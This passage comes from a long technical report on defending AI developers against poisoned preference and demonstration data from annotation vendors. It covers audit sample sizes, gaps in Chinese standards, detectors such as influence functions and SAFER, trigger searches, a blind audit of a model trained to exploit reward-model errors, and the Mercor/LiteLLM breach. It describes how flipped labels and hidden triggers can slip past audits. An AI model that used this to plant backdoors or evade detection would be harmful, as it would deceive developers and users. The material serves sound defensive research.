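| 1% | 27.46% | 57,589 | about 57,800 |

With eight items, the developer would flag anyone with five or more disagreements, which catches 86% of the people who flip everything and wrongly flags 3.8% of honest people. With six items and a threshold of four disagreements, the figures are 79.8% and 4.9%, so the formula's answer only just misses the target.

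The bottom row requires a sample larger than the entire dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, which had 42,537 comparisons. Halving the share of flipped labels quadruples the required sample, compared with doubling it for defects that auditors can recognize. The formula also assumes that the developer knows the honest rate exactly. If that rate were really 27.5%, the half-point error would be larger than the whole effect of flipping 1% of the labels.

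Auditing a random sample of the whole delivery is still useful against larger attacks. If a vendor's database administrator flipped 5% of the labels, spread evenly across all annotators, no individual annotator would look suspicious, but an audit of about 2,340 items would probably reveal the change. An attacker could make detection harder by flipping only the labels on close calls, where honest annotators already disagree often.

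### Auditing people and subjects

In the earlier delivery of 100,000 comparisons, all 1,000 hostile labels are among the 4,000 comparisons about drug interactions. If all 1,000 are flips, they raise disagreement across the whole delivery by 0.46 points, and the developer would need to audit nearly 58,000 items to notice. Among the drug comparisons, they raise it from 27% to 38.5%, which auditing about 100 of them would reveal.

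The developer doesn't know in advance which subject to check. If it divides the delivery into 25 subjects and accepts a 5% false-alarm risk for each, it should expect at least one false alarm in most clean deliveries. Reducing the risk to 0.2% per subject keeps the overall risk at about 5% but increases the sample to about 215 items per subject, or 5,400 in all. That is still less than a tenth of what the audit of the total required.

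The same problem arises with annotators. Suppose that five of 1,000 annotators flip every label. Auditing eight items from each annotator would flag about four of the five, along with 37 honest people, so about nine in ten of those flagged would be honest. Auditing 30 items each and flagging anyone with 17 or more disagreements would catch 98% of those who flip every label and flag fewer than one honest person in 1,000.

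Auditing 30 items from every annotator takes 30,000 judgments. The developer can instead audit eight items from each, then 30 new items from each of the roughly 41 people flagged in the first round. This takes about 9,200 judgments and catches 84% of the hostile annotators, with almost no false accusations. The second round must use new items because some people will have been flagged by chance.

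These checks don't catch an annotator who flips only a few labels. Someone who flips 5% would have to judge about 2,340 audited comparisons before the pattern showed. A cap of 1,000 comparisons per person would end their work long before that, so the developer depends on the cap itself for protection.

### What China's sampling rules would let through

China's standards are among the few public rules that specify a sample size and a pass mark for AI training data. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, requires people to check at least 4,000 random items from all the training data, and at least 96% must pass. It also requires a check of at least 10% of the data using keywords, classifiers and similar tools, with a pass mark of 98%.

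The national standard developed from these rules, GB/T 45654-2025, has been in force since November 2025. In CSET's translation, it keeps both pass marks but requires a separate sample of 4,000 for each type of data, such as text and images. These numbers appear in an appendix marked "for reference," and CSET finds it unclear how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are.

A pass mark of 96% allows 160 failures among 4,000 items. If every poisoned item failed the human check and every other item passed, a delivery would have these chances:

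| Share of poisoned items | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | practically 100% |
| 3% | over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 96% |
| 4% | 52% |
| 4.5% | 7% |
| 5% | 0.2% |

A sample of 4,000 items is large enough to measure the share of poisoned items well, but the threshold for accepting a delivery is too lenient. If 0.5% of the items were poisoned, auditors would expect to find 20 in the sample and would still accept the data under the rule. They would also accept a share of 3%, which was enough to change Rando and Tramèr's main model in two of their variations. The automated check is stricter, but a delivery of a million items with 1.9% recognizable poison would still pass it about 99% of the time.

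In practice, much more poisoned data could pass, because most of it wouldn't count as a failure. TC260 counts an item as passing if it has none of 31 listed risks, which include subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement. A comparison between two harmless responses therefore passes even if its label is deliberately wrong.

The sample could also miss contractors' data entirely, because it comes from all training data of a given type, including the documents from the first phase of training. If a developer had ten billion text items and only one million came from contractors, a sample of 4,000 would contain none of the contractors' items 67% of the time. GB/T 45654 also has a rule for individual data sources, which can be data providers. It excludes a source if a random check finds illegal or harmful content in more than 5% of its data, but doesn't specify how many items to check.

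The companion standard on annotation, GB/T 45674, comes closer to what a developer needs. The final text, published as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), lists data poisoning among the problems it addresses. It requires at least one reviewer to approve every item of safety data, and it prohibits the preferred response in a safety comparison from containing any of the listed risks. A reviewer who followed this rule would have to reject a comparison whose label had been flipped to favor the harmful response.

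The final text keeps the draft's 5% limit on failures in a batch of safety data, and below that limit the organizer must correct the errors found. The danger then comes from items reviewers miss. Suppose that 6% of a batch is poisoned and reviewers notice 80% of the poisoned items. They would find 4.8% of the batch to be poisoned, just under the limit, and the organizer would correct those items. The remaining 1.2% would go into training, more than twice the share that misled Rando and Tramèr's reward models.

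Data other than safety data gets much less review. Every batch needs a manual spot check, but the standard sets no sample size. Under the final text, safety data should make up at least 3% of a dataset, compared with 30% of fine-tuning annotations in the draft that CSET translated. An attacker who put a trigger into ordinary questions about travel or cooking could therefore avoid the full review, and possibly any review.

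### Who should do the auditing

A vendor that audits its own work has a financial interest in the outcome, and it can get a favorable result without falsifying any judgments. If 1% of a delivery is recognizably bad, a random sample of 100 items will contain no bad ones 37% of the time. A vendor that draws five such samples and reports only the best can show a spotless result 90% of the time. It could also draw the sample before delivery and repair only those items. The developer can prevent both by choosing the items itself after the vendor has handed over the final file.

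TC260's rules similarly let AI developers assess their own data instead of hiring an outside agency. The people responsible for the company, the assessment and its legal side must sign a self-assessment report. Their signatures show whom to blame, but they all work for the company that wants to pass.

Reviewers from the same workforce are inexpensive and already know the guidelines. For manual checks, the final annotation standard calls for randomly chosen annotators who did not work on the batch, an improvement on the draft, which used the ordinary reviewers. The final text is weaker on separating roles. The draft forbade any combination of roles, but the final text only forbids one person from being both annotator and reviewer in the same task, so an annotator could also be the arbitrator who settles disputes in that task.

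If 5% of a workforce is hostile and the software assigns audits at random, hostile auditors will approve only about 5% of the bad items. They can do more harm by failing honest colleagues. One hostile auditor who judged all 30 items from an honest annotator could get that person dismissed, so the developer should spread each annotator's items over many auditors. It should also hide the original label and the annotator's name, since an auditor who sees them may defer to a colleague or do a friend a favor. Honest auditors from the same workforce won't catch biases they share with it, and rushed ones will approve almost anything. TC260's 2024 rules required adequate time for every annotation task, but GB/T 45654 omits this requirement.

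A second vendor hired to audit the first has no reason to protect it, but may have a reason to reject good work if it hopes to take over the contract. Some people may also work for both vendors, under their own names or others. The developer can limit these problems by mixing unlabeled comparisons into the ordinary work of the second vendor's staff, so they don't know they are auditing anyone. Using a second vendor also reveals the developer's prompts to another company.

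The developer's own staff are the most independent of the vendor, but they are few and expensive. At one minute per comparison, the 5,400 judgments for 25 subjects would take 90 hours, and the 57,800 needed to detect 1% of flips in the total would take more than 960. Staff who wrote the guidelines may not notice that a guideline is harmful, and few of them could judge a question about children's doses. An employee could also be hostile and would have more access than any annotator. It seems best to use a second vendor for most of the audit and have the developer's staff judge a random part of it again, with outside specialists for medicine and law.

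The developer should also test the auditors, whoever they are. It can flip 50 clear-cut labels in the auditors' copy of the sample and let the auditors see the labels for this part of the test. If they catch 40, their true detection rate is probably between 66% and 90%. At a rate of 80%, the sample needed to detect a 0.5% share of recognizable defects grows from 598 items to 748. A sudden drop in one auditor's rate is also worth investigating.

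### Setting limits that tolerate honest disagreement

Using the same disagreement limit for everyone would penalize honest annotators with unusual tastes. If the developer audits 30 items and flags anyone with 17 or more disagreements, an honest annotator who usually disagrees with auditors 27% of the time has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flagged in each audit. The chance rises to 4.8% for an honest annotator who usually disagrees 40% of the time because they work on divisive subjects or come from a different background than the auditors. The developer should therefore compare annotators with others who judged the same subject under the same version of the guidelines.

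It can also base individual limits on clear-cut items, those on which several auditors independently agree before they see the annotator's label. If honest annotators disagree with the auditors on only 5% of these, someone who flips 5% of their labels would stand out after about 180 items instead of 2,340. Each item needs several auditors, so the number of judgments falls by less than the number of items. This method also misses a saboteur who flips labels only on borderline items.

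For close calls, the direction of the disagreements is more informative than their number. On vendor A's drug question, 60% of honest annotators prefer the cautious answer. Auditors with the same preferences would disagree with 48% of honest labels, with the disagreements split evenly between the two directions. If a quarter of the annotators are hostile and always choose the reassuring answer, total disagreement rises only to 51%, a change that would take about 1,700 items to detect. But in 33% of all comparisons, the auditor now prefers the cautious answer and the annotator the reassuring one, while the reverse happens in only 18%. Detecting this imbalance would take about 140 items.

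The imbalance wouldn't prove sabotage, because vendor A with a quarter of its annotators hostile would favor the cautious answer 45% of the time, the same rate as vendor B with honest annotators. An auditor can tell the two cases apart only by looking at each annotator's records. At vendor B, most annotators would choose the cautious answer near 45% of the time. At vendor A, three quarters would choose it near 60% of the time and the rest would never choose it. An annotator with vendor B's usual preference would choose the reassuring answer 20 times in a row only once in about 156,000 attempts.

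A labeler whose work on one subject looks slanted could still be honest. A nurse, for example, might think that chatbots frighten patients for no reason. The developer should sample more of that person's work and ask them to explain a few choices before it withholds pay or removes anyone. In the meantime, it can keep the person's labels on that subject out of training, which does little harm if the accusation is wrong.

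## Searching the data and the trained model for manipulation

A human audit covers only a sample, so it can easily miss 50 poisoned items among 100,000. Software can examine every item in a delivery, and the developer can test the trained model for unintended behavior. Both searches work much better if the developer can guess what an attacker would want.

### Comparing every label with other vendors' data

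The developer can train a reward model on comparisons from its other vendors, then use it to calculate the loss of each label in the new delivery. The loss is high when the label conflicts with the model's ranking of the pair.

A high loss on a single label is weak evidence of manipulation. The 7B reward model that Rando and Tramèr trained on unaltered data ranked about 27% of pairs differently from the annotators. A similar model would conflict with about 270,000 labels in a delivery of a million honestly labeled comparisons, so the developer has to look for clusters of conflicting labels.

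Suppose that 1,000 annotators each judge 40 comparisons in each of 25 subjects. An honest annotator's labels would conflict with the model on about 11 of the 40 in any subject. Someone who flipped every label about drugs would have about 29 conflicts in that subject. Using only computer time, the developer can flag anyone with 24 or more conflicts in one subject. This would catch the person who flipped the drug labels about 98% of the time and produce, on average, less than one false alarm across all 25,000 combinations of annotator and subject.

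As with human audits, using a single limit for everyone is more likely to flag honest people with unusual tastes. Someone whose labels conflict with the model 40% of the time has nearly a one in five chance of reaching 24 conflicts in at least one subject. The other vendors' labels may also be slanted, which would make honest labels from this vendor look wrong. A flag is therefore only a reason to audit more of someone's work. An attacker who spreads the flips over 40 accounts would avoid being flagged, so the developer should also total the conflicts by subject across all annotators.

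### Searching for repeated strings

To look for triggers, the developer can count the words and phrases in the delivered prompts and list those that are far more common there than in other vendors' data. For preference data, it can also check how often the labels on comparisons containing each phrase conflict with the reward model's ranking. If an attacker added "SUDO" to 212 prompts and flipped the labels, about 155 of those labels would conflict, compared with 57 for an ordinary phrase that appears as often.

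This takes little work and would probably expose a careless attacker, but it won't expose one who uses a dialect as the trigger, as Abbas and colleagues did. A common sentence like the ones in *PoisonBench* may not stand out by frequency either. Demonstrations have no second response to compare, so the developer can check only the counts and the text.

### Automatic anomaly detectors

Other detectors look for items that produce unusual activity inside a trained model. One, called spectral signatures, measures how far the model's internal numbers for each item lie from the average, along the direction in which those numbers vary most. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) tested it on poisoned training examples for code-completion models. Discarding 2% of the training data removed more than half of the poisoned examples in every attack but one. The defender needed the model's weights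 and a guess at the share of poisoned data. The models tested were small, with 350 million weights.

Those attackers had altered the text. If an attacker only flips a label, both responses are ordinary, and such a detector has less to find. Baumgärtner and colleagues call detection ineffective against poisoned preferences, even though their attackers wrote whole comparisons. The researchers had more success limiting the damage by training the reward model and the language model on separate data. In *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which covers image-generating models, at least one statistical detector flagged a smaller share of poisoned pairs than of clean ones.

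*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the most discouraging test on language models. The test used 30,000 harmlessness comparisons and a reward model built from LLaMA-7B. The attacker picked a target response that a reward model trained on unaltered labels scored very low, then flipped the comparisons in which the losing response most resembled it. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, was enough to raise the target response above practically all others, and it hardly changed the reward model's general accuracy.

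Wu and colleagues then tried three defenses. One used spectral signatures to remove outliers. Another trained a model, removed the comparisons with the highest loss and trained again. The third, ALIBI, randomized the data and corrected for this statistically. None had a significant effect in the language-model experiment, though the researchers ran it only once. ALIBI did better on product recommendations. When an attack altered 10% of the data, ALIBI cut its success rate from 100% to about 60% for promoting an item and to about 40% for demoting one.

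Removing high-loss items probably failed because the model had trained on the flipped labels. The dataset contained many identical responses, so the model could learn the attacker's ranking from consistent flips, which would lower the loss on the flipped items. A reward model trained only on other vendors' data doesn't have this weakness, unless the same attacker also works for those vendors.

### Influence functions

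An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied this to reward models. They begin with a small set of trusted comparisons, called a validation set, and calculate for each training comparison d

I(d) = − ∇L_val(θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇ℓ(d; θ)

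Here θ denotes the reward model's weights. The last factor, the slope of the loss on d, gives the direction in which d pushes the weights. H describes how sharply the total training loss curves, and its inverse converts that push into a change in the weights. The first factor gives the effect of that change on the validation loss. A positive score means counting d more heavily would make the model worse on the trusted comparisons.

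The toy reward model from the warfarin example illustrates the signs of the scores. Suppose the validation set has one correctly labeled comparison about another drug, with the same two features. If we leave out H for simplicity, a flipped warfarin label scores 0.62 × 0.38 × 2 = +0.47, and an unflipped one scores −0.38 × 0.38 × 2 = −0.29.

Calculating H exactly is impractical for a large model, so Min and colleagues approximated it and compressed each example's slope from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 comparisons, compressing the slopes took 11.1 hours and calculating the scores then took 92 seconds.

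They tested the method on 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons with a reward model based on Llama-3-8B. They flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor longer responses in one version, and 4.17% to favor flattery and agreement with the user in another. A label flipped for length scored higher than an unflipped one 80% of the time, and a label flipped for flattery did so 71% of the time. Other scoring methods reached about 60%, and guessing gives 50%.

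They also ran the length check on Anthropic's original labels and asked people to review the 100 most suspicious. The reviewers judged 47 wrong and 38 correct, and called 15 ties. Among 100 random labels, they judged 13 wrong. The check is a good way to find mistakes, but more than half of the labels it flagged weren't mistakes, so a developer shouldn't delete them without review.

An 80% score is much less useful when poisoned labels are rare. If the scores of flipped and honest labels follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that flags 5% of honest labels catches about a third of the flipped ones. In Rando and Tramèr's dataset, which has 212 poisoned comparisons among 42,537, that cutoff would flag about 70 poisoned comparisons and 2,100 honest ones.

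The validation set also has to fit the attack. To find length bias, Min and colleagues used one that favored concise responses, and as few as 50 comparisons were enough. When they took the validation set from a different dataset, the figure for length fell from 80% to 62%. A developer worried about drug advice could have pharmacists label 50 comparisons on that subject. But if no trusted comparison contains "SUDO," the poisoned ones may have little effect on the validation loss, in which case the method would be unlikely to rank them highly.

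### SAFER and the features inside a reward model

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for labels that conflict with what a reward model has learned about safety. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often tell what a feature represents. For example, one feature responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content.

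The researchers trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They searched the autoencoder's 16,384 features for those that were much more active in preferred responses than in rejected ones, or the reverse. GPT-4o rated these features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32. They then scored each comparison by how much safer the preferred response looked than the rejected one.

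They planted bad labels by flipping the comparisons with the highest scores, and cleaned the data by removing those with the lowest. The table gives the retrained models' scores on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench, a public test of reward models.

| Change to the training data | Safety, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 1B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 94.9 | 89.4 | 89.1 |
| Flip 0.5%, chosen by SAFER | 83.1 | 86.9 | 89.1 | 90.8 |
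| Flip 5%, chosen by SAFER | 71.8 | 75.1 | 91.3 | 90.5 |
| Flip 5% at random | 92.8 | 93.9 | 84.1 | 84.6 |
| Remove 4%, chosen by SAFER | 94.2 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 90.9 |
| Remove 4% at random | 93.0 | 94.3 | 91.1 | 92.7 |

Flipping chosen labels clearly did damage, which a developer who checked only chat performance would have missed. The gains from removing bad labels are modest. Flipping 0.5% of labels at random raised the smaller model's safety score by 0.9 points, so a gain of 1.9 points is not far above chance variation. Removing more than 4% brought no further improvement.

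Shi and colleagues removed labels only from the original data, so they did not test whether their method finds planted flips. Their formula suggests it could find some, because flipping a label reverses the sign of its score. The comparisons their attack would flip first would move from the top of the ranking to the bottom, where a developer using the same features would remove them first. However, features about safety would not reveal flips meant to promote a company.

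### Training methods that tolerate bad labels

If the developer can't find the bad labels, it can try to train in a way that reduces their effect. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two versions of DPO that assume a share ε of the labels is flipped at random. Let A be the loss of the recorded label and B the loss that the opposite label would have. The two versions use

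cDPO: (1 − ε) × A + ε × B

rDPO: ( (1 − ε) × A − ε × B ) / (1 − 2ε)

The rDPO formula cancels out random flips on average. In the warfarin example, the correct label has a loss of 0.47 and the flipped one 0.97. With ε at 10%, rDPO changes these to 0.41 and 1.04. If nine of ten annotators record the correct label, the adjusted losses average 0.47, the same as the original loss with no flips. But the correction increases uncertainty. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that grows with 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.25 when 10% of labels are flipped and 2.5 when 30% are.

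An attacker chooses which labels to flip. In the earlier delivery of 100,000 comparisons, hostile labels make up 1% of all labels but 25% of the labels on comparisons about drugs, and they always favor the reassuring answer. The next table shows how often a model would give the cautious answer under each version, assuming that τ is 0.1 and that vendor A's honest annotators prefer the cautious answer 60% of the time.

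| Training method | All labels honest | 25% of drug labels hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 98% | 12% |
| cDPO, ε = 1% | 98% | 12% |
| rDPO, ε = 1% | 98% | 11% |
| cDPO, ε = 25% | 88% | 27% |
| rDPO, ε = 25% | over 99% | 2% |

Using the true overall flip rate of 1% does not help, and using the true rate for drugs makes rDPO's results worse. Random flips pull every preference toward an even split, so rDPO corrects for them by pushing preferences away from it. Here the hostile labels have already given the reassuring answer a majority, and rDPO enlarges that majority. cDPO pulls preferences toward an even split, which weakens both the attack and what the model learned from honest annotators.

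*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes estimating a separate flip probability for each comparison. The method ignores a label when this probability is one half and can train on the opposite label when it is higher. This suits clustered errors better, but only if the estimates are accurate. Wrong estimates could reverse the labels of an honest minority.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a defense against chosen flips. In its simplified model, the effect of flipping a label depends only on how far apart the two responses' features are, so the developer can calculate it before training without knowing which labels are false. The developer then deletes the K comparisons that could do the most harm, or gives them less weight. If N is the number of comparisons and δ is the largest possible effect among those kept,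 K or fewer flips can shift the slope of the training loss by at most K × δ/(N − K), apart from the error caused by deleting honest data.

They flipped 30% of 160,000 comparisons and measured how far the trained model ended up from one trained on clean data. When the attacker flipped the comparisons with the greatest possible effect, deletion cut this distance from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the easiest case for the defense because deletion removes exactly the comparisons that the attacker flipped. Against an attacker with a specific target, deletion combined with a penalty for moving away from the starting model left a distance of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone.

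Yang and colleagues call 30% a severe stress test. With smaller attacks, the harm from deleting good data could outweigh the benefit. The guarantee also fails if the developer sets K too low, and it doesn't yet extend to full language models.

### Training with and without one vendor's data

A developer can measure a vendor's effect by training one small model on the full mixture and another with that vendor's data replaced by an equal amount from other vendors, then comparing their answers to the same prompts. It should train each version at least twice with different random seeds to see how much the answers vary by chance. Testing five vendors this way takes at least 12 training runs.

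This comparison would readily show that vendor B's labels make a model less cautious about drugs, but not whether the cause was sabotage, recruitment or the guidelines. It could also point to the wrong vendor. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment with old-fashioned bird names, the odd behavior became common only after they added honest examples. If a different vendor had supplied those examples, leaving them out would have almost eliminated the behavior and made that vendor look guilty. The developer should therefore also leave out pairs of vendors before it accuses anyone.

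A planted trigger will not appear in this comparison unless the test prompts contain it.

### Searching a trained model for triggers

The largest public effort to find triggers was TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches, both applied to finished models.

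Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the investigator has similar models for comparison, but it is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion works backward from unwanted behavior to an input that produces it. It takes far more computing power than weight analysis, but was arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitions.

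Neither solved the problem for large language models. Reese and colleagues say that traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for these models because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract concepts or the course of a conversation. They also found that models develop triggers by accident when they learn false shortcuts from ordinary data, so finding a trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it. Completely removing a known trigger without harming the model is still an unsolved problem.

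A developer checking a vendor has the training data, whereas these investigators focused on models whose training data they might never see. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows ten billion two-word triggers. But if an attack through demonstrations needs about 50 examples, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the trigger must appear in the delivery about 50 times. A delivery of 100,000 prompts with 50 words each contains about five million pairs of adjacent words, so at most 100,000 different two-word phrases can appear that often. The developer can add each of these phrases to a few test prompts and compare the answers of the models trained with and without the vendor's data.

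Fu and colleagues found that a poisoned model can also respond to triggers that were not in the poisoned data. A search may therefore reveal the behavior without finding the exact trigger phrase used in that data, but blocking the phrase it finds may not stop the behavior.

### Blind audits

In a blind audit, researchers plant an aim in a model and ask others to discover it. Anthropic ran the best-known one in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The company trained a model to exploit errors in reward models and gave it to four teams without telling them this. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and they found the hidden aim using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and probing conversations. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and didn't find the aim.

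Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, but the result suggests a customer who can only query a model should not expect to find a planted aim. An aim that affects many conversations also gives auditors more to find than a trigger no ordinary user types.

### Matching the check to the problem

The table compares the checks by the access they need and the problems they are likely to reveal or reduce. Several entries are inferences, because researchers have rarely tested the same method on all three problems.

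| Check | Access needed | Careless work | Broad slant | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with a reward model, by annotator and subject | Labels, annotators' identities, other vendors' data | Good | Good, but can't separate taste from sabotage | Poor, unless grouped by phrase |
| Repeated strings | Delivered text | Finds copied text | Poor | Good for unusual strings only |
| Influence functions | Weights, training data, trusted comparisons | Good | Good if the trusted set targets the slant | Poor without the trigger in the trusted set |
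| SAFER | Reward model's weights, training data | Some | Safety only | Untested |
| cDPO and rDPO | Control of training, estimated flip rate | Good if errors are random | Poor | Poor |
| Training without one vendor | All training data, repeated training runs | Some | Good | Only if test prompts contain the trigger |
| Trigger inversion | Weights, much computing power | None | None | Some chance in small models |

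The developer's best chance of finding a rare trigger is to take frequent phrases from the delivery and test them on models trained with and without that delivery. This test would still miss a trigger that consists of a style or a subject. The developer can also write test prompts in several dialects and on its most sensitive subjects, but it has to think of the right dialects and subjects.

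## Protecting data at the vendor and responding to a breach

An intruder in a vendor's systems can change labels after honest annotators submit them, and vetting annotators does not prevent this. The best-documented breach of a data vendor happened at Mercor in March 2026. The public evidence is of theft, but the way the thieves got in also shows how someone might get close enough to alter training data.

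### How the intruders reached Mercor

The attack began two suppliers away from Mercor. According to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), it was part of a campaign that started on March 19 with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services, used Trivy.

*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), lists three weaknesses that let the attackers in. LiteLLM had not pinned the Trivy scanner to a specific version, so a compromised version could run. It ran the scanner in the same environment as the rest of its build process. It also kept long-lived publishing credentials in that environment, where the compromised scanner could read them.

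On March 24 at 10:39 UTC, the attackers used these credentials to upload a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, to PyPI, the public registry where programmers get Python software. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack, noticed the malware only because a bug in it crashed a computer.

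The malware searched each computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. It estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were set to fetch the latest version automatically.

Reports differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, a figure much of the press repeated. PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours, ending around 13:38.

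The 40-minute figure can't be right if PyPI's records are accurate, because PyPI received its first malware report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI doesn't specify which of the two uploads it counts from, so the quarantine began at about 13:11 or 13:24, close to Snyk's time. LiteLLM tells users to check anything they installed between 10:39 and 16:00, which is the safer window for an investigation. Computers may also have kept copies of the malicious versions and installed them later.

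Mercor's exposure lasted much longer than any of these figures. Mercor told affected contractors in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that the malware had let an intruder into some of its systems between March 24 and 30, and that the intruder had downloaded data. A customer that checked only the hours when the package was available would miss almost all of that week.

### What Mercor confirmed and what the hackers claimed

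At the turn of the month, Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM attack had affected it. Lapsus$, a hacking group known for extortion, had claimed to hold up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the group published samples, including what looked like Slack data and videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Mercor didn't answer her questions about the claim.

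The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) breaks the four terabytes down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. It presents the total as Mercor's finding, but the figure comes from the hackers. It also dates the malicious releases to March 27, the day of a related attack on a different package.

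Mercor's customers responded to the breach in different ways. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether its proprietary training data had been exposed, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), which relays a WIRED report. Anthropic had not commented publicly by early April.

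A contractor filed the first class action over the Mercor breach on April 1, alleging that it had exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. By April 23 there were at least seven such suits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the stolen material included facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor disputes the claims and called them speculative.

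On June 25, Mercor (2026) announced that its investigation had found that the breach affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. This may be compatible with the lawsuits' figure of 40,000 people, which would be about 0.8% of five million. Mercor also described the impact on customers' information as very limited, since many customers have the work done on their own platforms.

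Mercor also said that all frontier labs had increased their work with it over the previous few months. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta has ended its relationship with Mercor. The two accounts seem to conflict, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

### Whether the intruder could have altered data

Neither Mercor's statements nor the press reports mention altered training data. The malware was built to collect database passwords and cloud keys, which often allow their holder to change records as well as read them. The intruder might therefore have been able to alter data, but Mercor hasn't said which credentials the intruder obtained or whether any allowed changes.

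Mercor's silence about altered data is only weak evidence that nothing was changed, because breach notices are meant to tell people that their personal information has leaked, and a flipped preference label isn't personal information. A customer should therefore ask the vendor whether the stolen credentials could be used to change data in the customer's project, and whether the database logs show any unexplained changes between March 24 and 30.

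Theft could also make later poisoning easier. Someone with a stolen copy of a project's data and guidelines could search the data for the most influential comparisons, as Pathmanathan and colleagues did. That person could then join the project as an annotator, knowing which hidden test questions to answer honestly. No one is reported to have done this with Mercor's data.

### Public documents at Scale AI

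Intruders can sometimes reach a vendor's files without stealing a password. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI kept working documents for customers including Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. There was no sign that anyone had used this access to tamper with a project.

An editable instruction document is a more attractive target than a database of labels. If an outsider added a line telling annotators to prefer answers without medical warnings, hundreds of honest people might follow it, and checking who submitted each label and when would not reveal the change. A vendor should protect its instructions at least as carefully as its labels, and the developer should compare the version that annotators see with the one it approved.

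In both the Mercor breach and the 2026 incidents linked to Irregular, a firm that tests AI models, several developers depended on a single supplier. The Irregular incidents did not involve tampering with training data.

### Signing each item

The developer can detect later changes by having software sign each item when the annotator submits it. The software first computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the item that changes if anyone alters even one character. It then uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature that anyone can check but only the key holder can make.

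For the warfarin comparison, the signed record should include the prompt, both responses, the label w, the annotator's number, the time and the version of the guidelines. If an intruder later changes w from 1 to −1, the signature no longer matches the record.

A signature shows which key signed a label, but false labels from a saboteur and labels submitted with an annotator's stolen login also get valid signatures.

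Where the signing key is stored also matters. If it is in the vendor's server settings, one of the places the LiteLLM malware searched, an intruder can change a label and sign the new record. Similarly, PyPI accepted the malicious versions of LiteLLM because the attackers had genuine publishing credentials. It is safer to send each annotator's submission straight to the developer's own system and sign it there.

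### Provenance records and append-only storage

Signatures on separate items don't reveal that an item is missing. If an intruder deletes all 300 conversations about children's doses from a delivery, every signature on the rest is still valid. Append-only storage, which lets people add records but not change or remove them, can expose this if each record's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

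h_i = H( h_(i−1), record_i )

Here H is the hash function and h_i is the fingerprint stored with record i. Changing or deleting record 500 changes the fingerprint of every record after it. The developer needs only the latest fingerprint each evening, which is 32 bytes with the common SHA-256 function. If an intruder then rewrites the vendor's whole log, the new fingerprint won't match the developer's copy. The intruder can still add false records or alter a genuine one before it enters the log.

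The US National Security Agency and its partner agencies recommend a similar arrangement in *AI Data Security* (May 2025). They advise organizations to sign original data and have whoever revises it sign the revision. They also recommend a signed provenance database with an append-only ledger of changes, so that no single party can manipulate the data undetected. These measures are useful against intruders and dishonest administrators, but they give little protection against an annotator who submits false labels from the start, because the ledger would preserve those labels unchanged.

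Provenance records also create a privacy risk, as the suits against Mercor illustrate. The log needs an ID number for each annotator, but the vendor can keep names and identity documents in a separate system with different credentials.

### Limiting what a stolen password opens

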